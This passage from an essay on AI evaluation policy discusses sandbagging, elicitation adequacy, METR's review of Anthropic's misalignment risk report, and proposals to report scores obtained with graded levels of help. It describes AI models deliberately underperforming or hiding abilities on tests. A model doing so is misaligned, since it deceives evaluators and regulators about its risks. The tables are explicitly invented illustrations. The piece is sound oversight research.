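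Clymer thinks sandbagging could be hard, though less so for abilities that nobody knows how to predict. If a model holds back on only a few tasks, its scores on them may look odd beside the rest, and if it holds back on many, ordinary training may correct it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. One assumption is that elicitation was adequate. They think developers may be able to justify this for misuse, but see no current way to justify it for autonomous models. They would also halt development of high-risk systems when the justification is inadequate, so their rule could amount to a ban on further development for now. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to accept weaker evidence about what models can do, or argue that models are safe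 for reasons other than inability to cause harm.

METR faced this problem in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

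In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that the first arguments of this kind may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Such arguments are reasonable while a model is clearly too weak to do serious damage. But the developer has to make them again for each stronger model, and they depend on elicitation in the situation where it is hardest to check. If a model were hiding its ability, both the developer and the reviewer could be wrong for the same reason.

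### What a standard could borrow from psychology

No regulator appears to require graded help. The requirements below are inferences from research on people and from the experiments on AI models described in earlier sections.

Evaluators should report unaided and assisted scores separately. The table shows how they might do this for an imaginary model whose weights are secret. The task is to break into a simulated company network, and the model has 200 attempts at each level, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

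| Help | Who could supply it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | 0 (0%) |
| Better scaffold and tools | An amateur using public software | 4 (2%) |
| Description of the flaw | Anyone, once the flaw is public | 38 (19%) |
| Plan of attack | A criminal group with a security expert | 90 (45%) |
| Fine-tuning on past attacks | Someone with the weights | 124 (62%) |

Reporting only the unaided score would make the model look harmless, and reporting only the 62% would exaggerate what an amateur could do with it. With the whole table, a regulator can match the score to the threat. The last row would apply to far more people if the developer later published the weights, and it may matter even for a closed model if customers can fine-tune the model through a paid service. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls such services a major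 security risk and recommends that companies report a similar pair of results, with and without safeguards.

Reporting assisted and unaided scores separately would also improve one exemption in the EU's Code. A developer need not bring in outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks. But two models with the same unaided score can respond very differently to help, so the developer should compare their assisted scores too.

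Evaluators should script and fix the levels of help before the test. Caffrey and colleagues found that dynamic tests predicted children's achievement better when examiners gave every child the same help. For AI models, the stronger reason is that a regulator can compare two developers' results only if both gave their models the same hints. Evaluators should report any runs with tailored help separately.

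Evaluators should state the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts and how the score changed with spending. They should also say who wrote the hints and whether that person knew the solution. If a helper responds to the model during the test, the standard should require a comparison with a helper who doesn't know the answer. Facilitated communication shows that sincere helpers can supply answers without realizing it, so a signed statement that they didn't reveal anything would not be enough.

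Finally, evaluators should check their predictions against what happens later. Suppose they test a model on 200 tasks and find that it can do 60 of them with the help a criminal group could supply. Over the next year, people get the same model to do 15 more of the tasks with similar help. The evaluators then missed at least 15 tasks the model could do, or 20% of the 75 now known.

This would provide a first estimate of the miss rate, which nobody currently knows. With a miss rate of 20%, a failed test would lower a 30% chance that a model has some ability to about 8%. To collect the data, developers would have to keep old models available and retest them. Some already plan regular tests. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft has committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

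AI models make large gains from better tools and budgets, which is a stronger reason to test them with help than the evidence from children, whose assisted scores usually improve predictions only a little. Psychology mainly contributes ways to keep the results interpretable.

### False alarms, expense and publication

Giving models more help during an evaluation leads to more false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 50 models could really enable a serious attack. The numbers in the table are invented.

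| Standard | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | 2 of 5 | 1 of 45 |
| Help that likely misusers could supply | 4 of 5 | 5 of 45 |
| Help without limit | 5 of 5 | 30 of 45 |

Testing models with realistic help instead of unaided catches two more dangerous models and adds four false alarms. Removing the limit on help catches one more dangerous model and adds another 25 false alarms. That could be worthwhile if the extra model might help someone start a pandemic. But if tests flag 35 of 50 models, developers and regulators may stop taking the results seriously, and harmless models may reach users late or with needless restrictions.

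A large company can afford the computing. A test with 40 tasks, five levels of help and 200 attempts at each level takes 40,000 runs, or about $400,000 at $10 a run. Most academic groups could not afford that, and longer tasks cost more. Experts also have to write the hints and check the results. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that the period of quick elicitation with little computing is ending. Evaluators can save money by giving hints only on tasks the model fails alone, as long as they also rerun those tasks without hints.

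Publishing the methods can help people who want to misuse AI. A good series of hints for making a pathogen is partly a set of instructions, and a scaffold that brings out a model's skill at cyberattacks works for criminals too. Evaluators could publish the scores, the budget and a general description of each level, and show the hints only to regulators and independent reviewers. The EU's Code already allows something similar, since developers keep detailed records for the EU's AI Office and publish summaries without sensitive material.

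Secrecy makes outside review more important. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In December 2025, none of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's current policy goes further by letting external reviewers publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information. However, it requires an external review only when Anthropic has redacted important information about a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.
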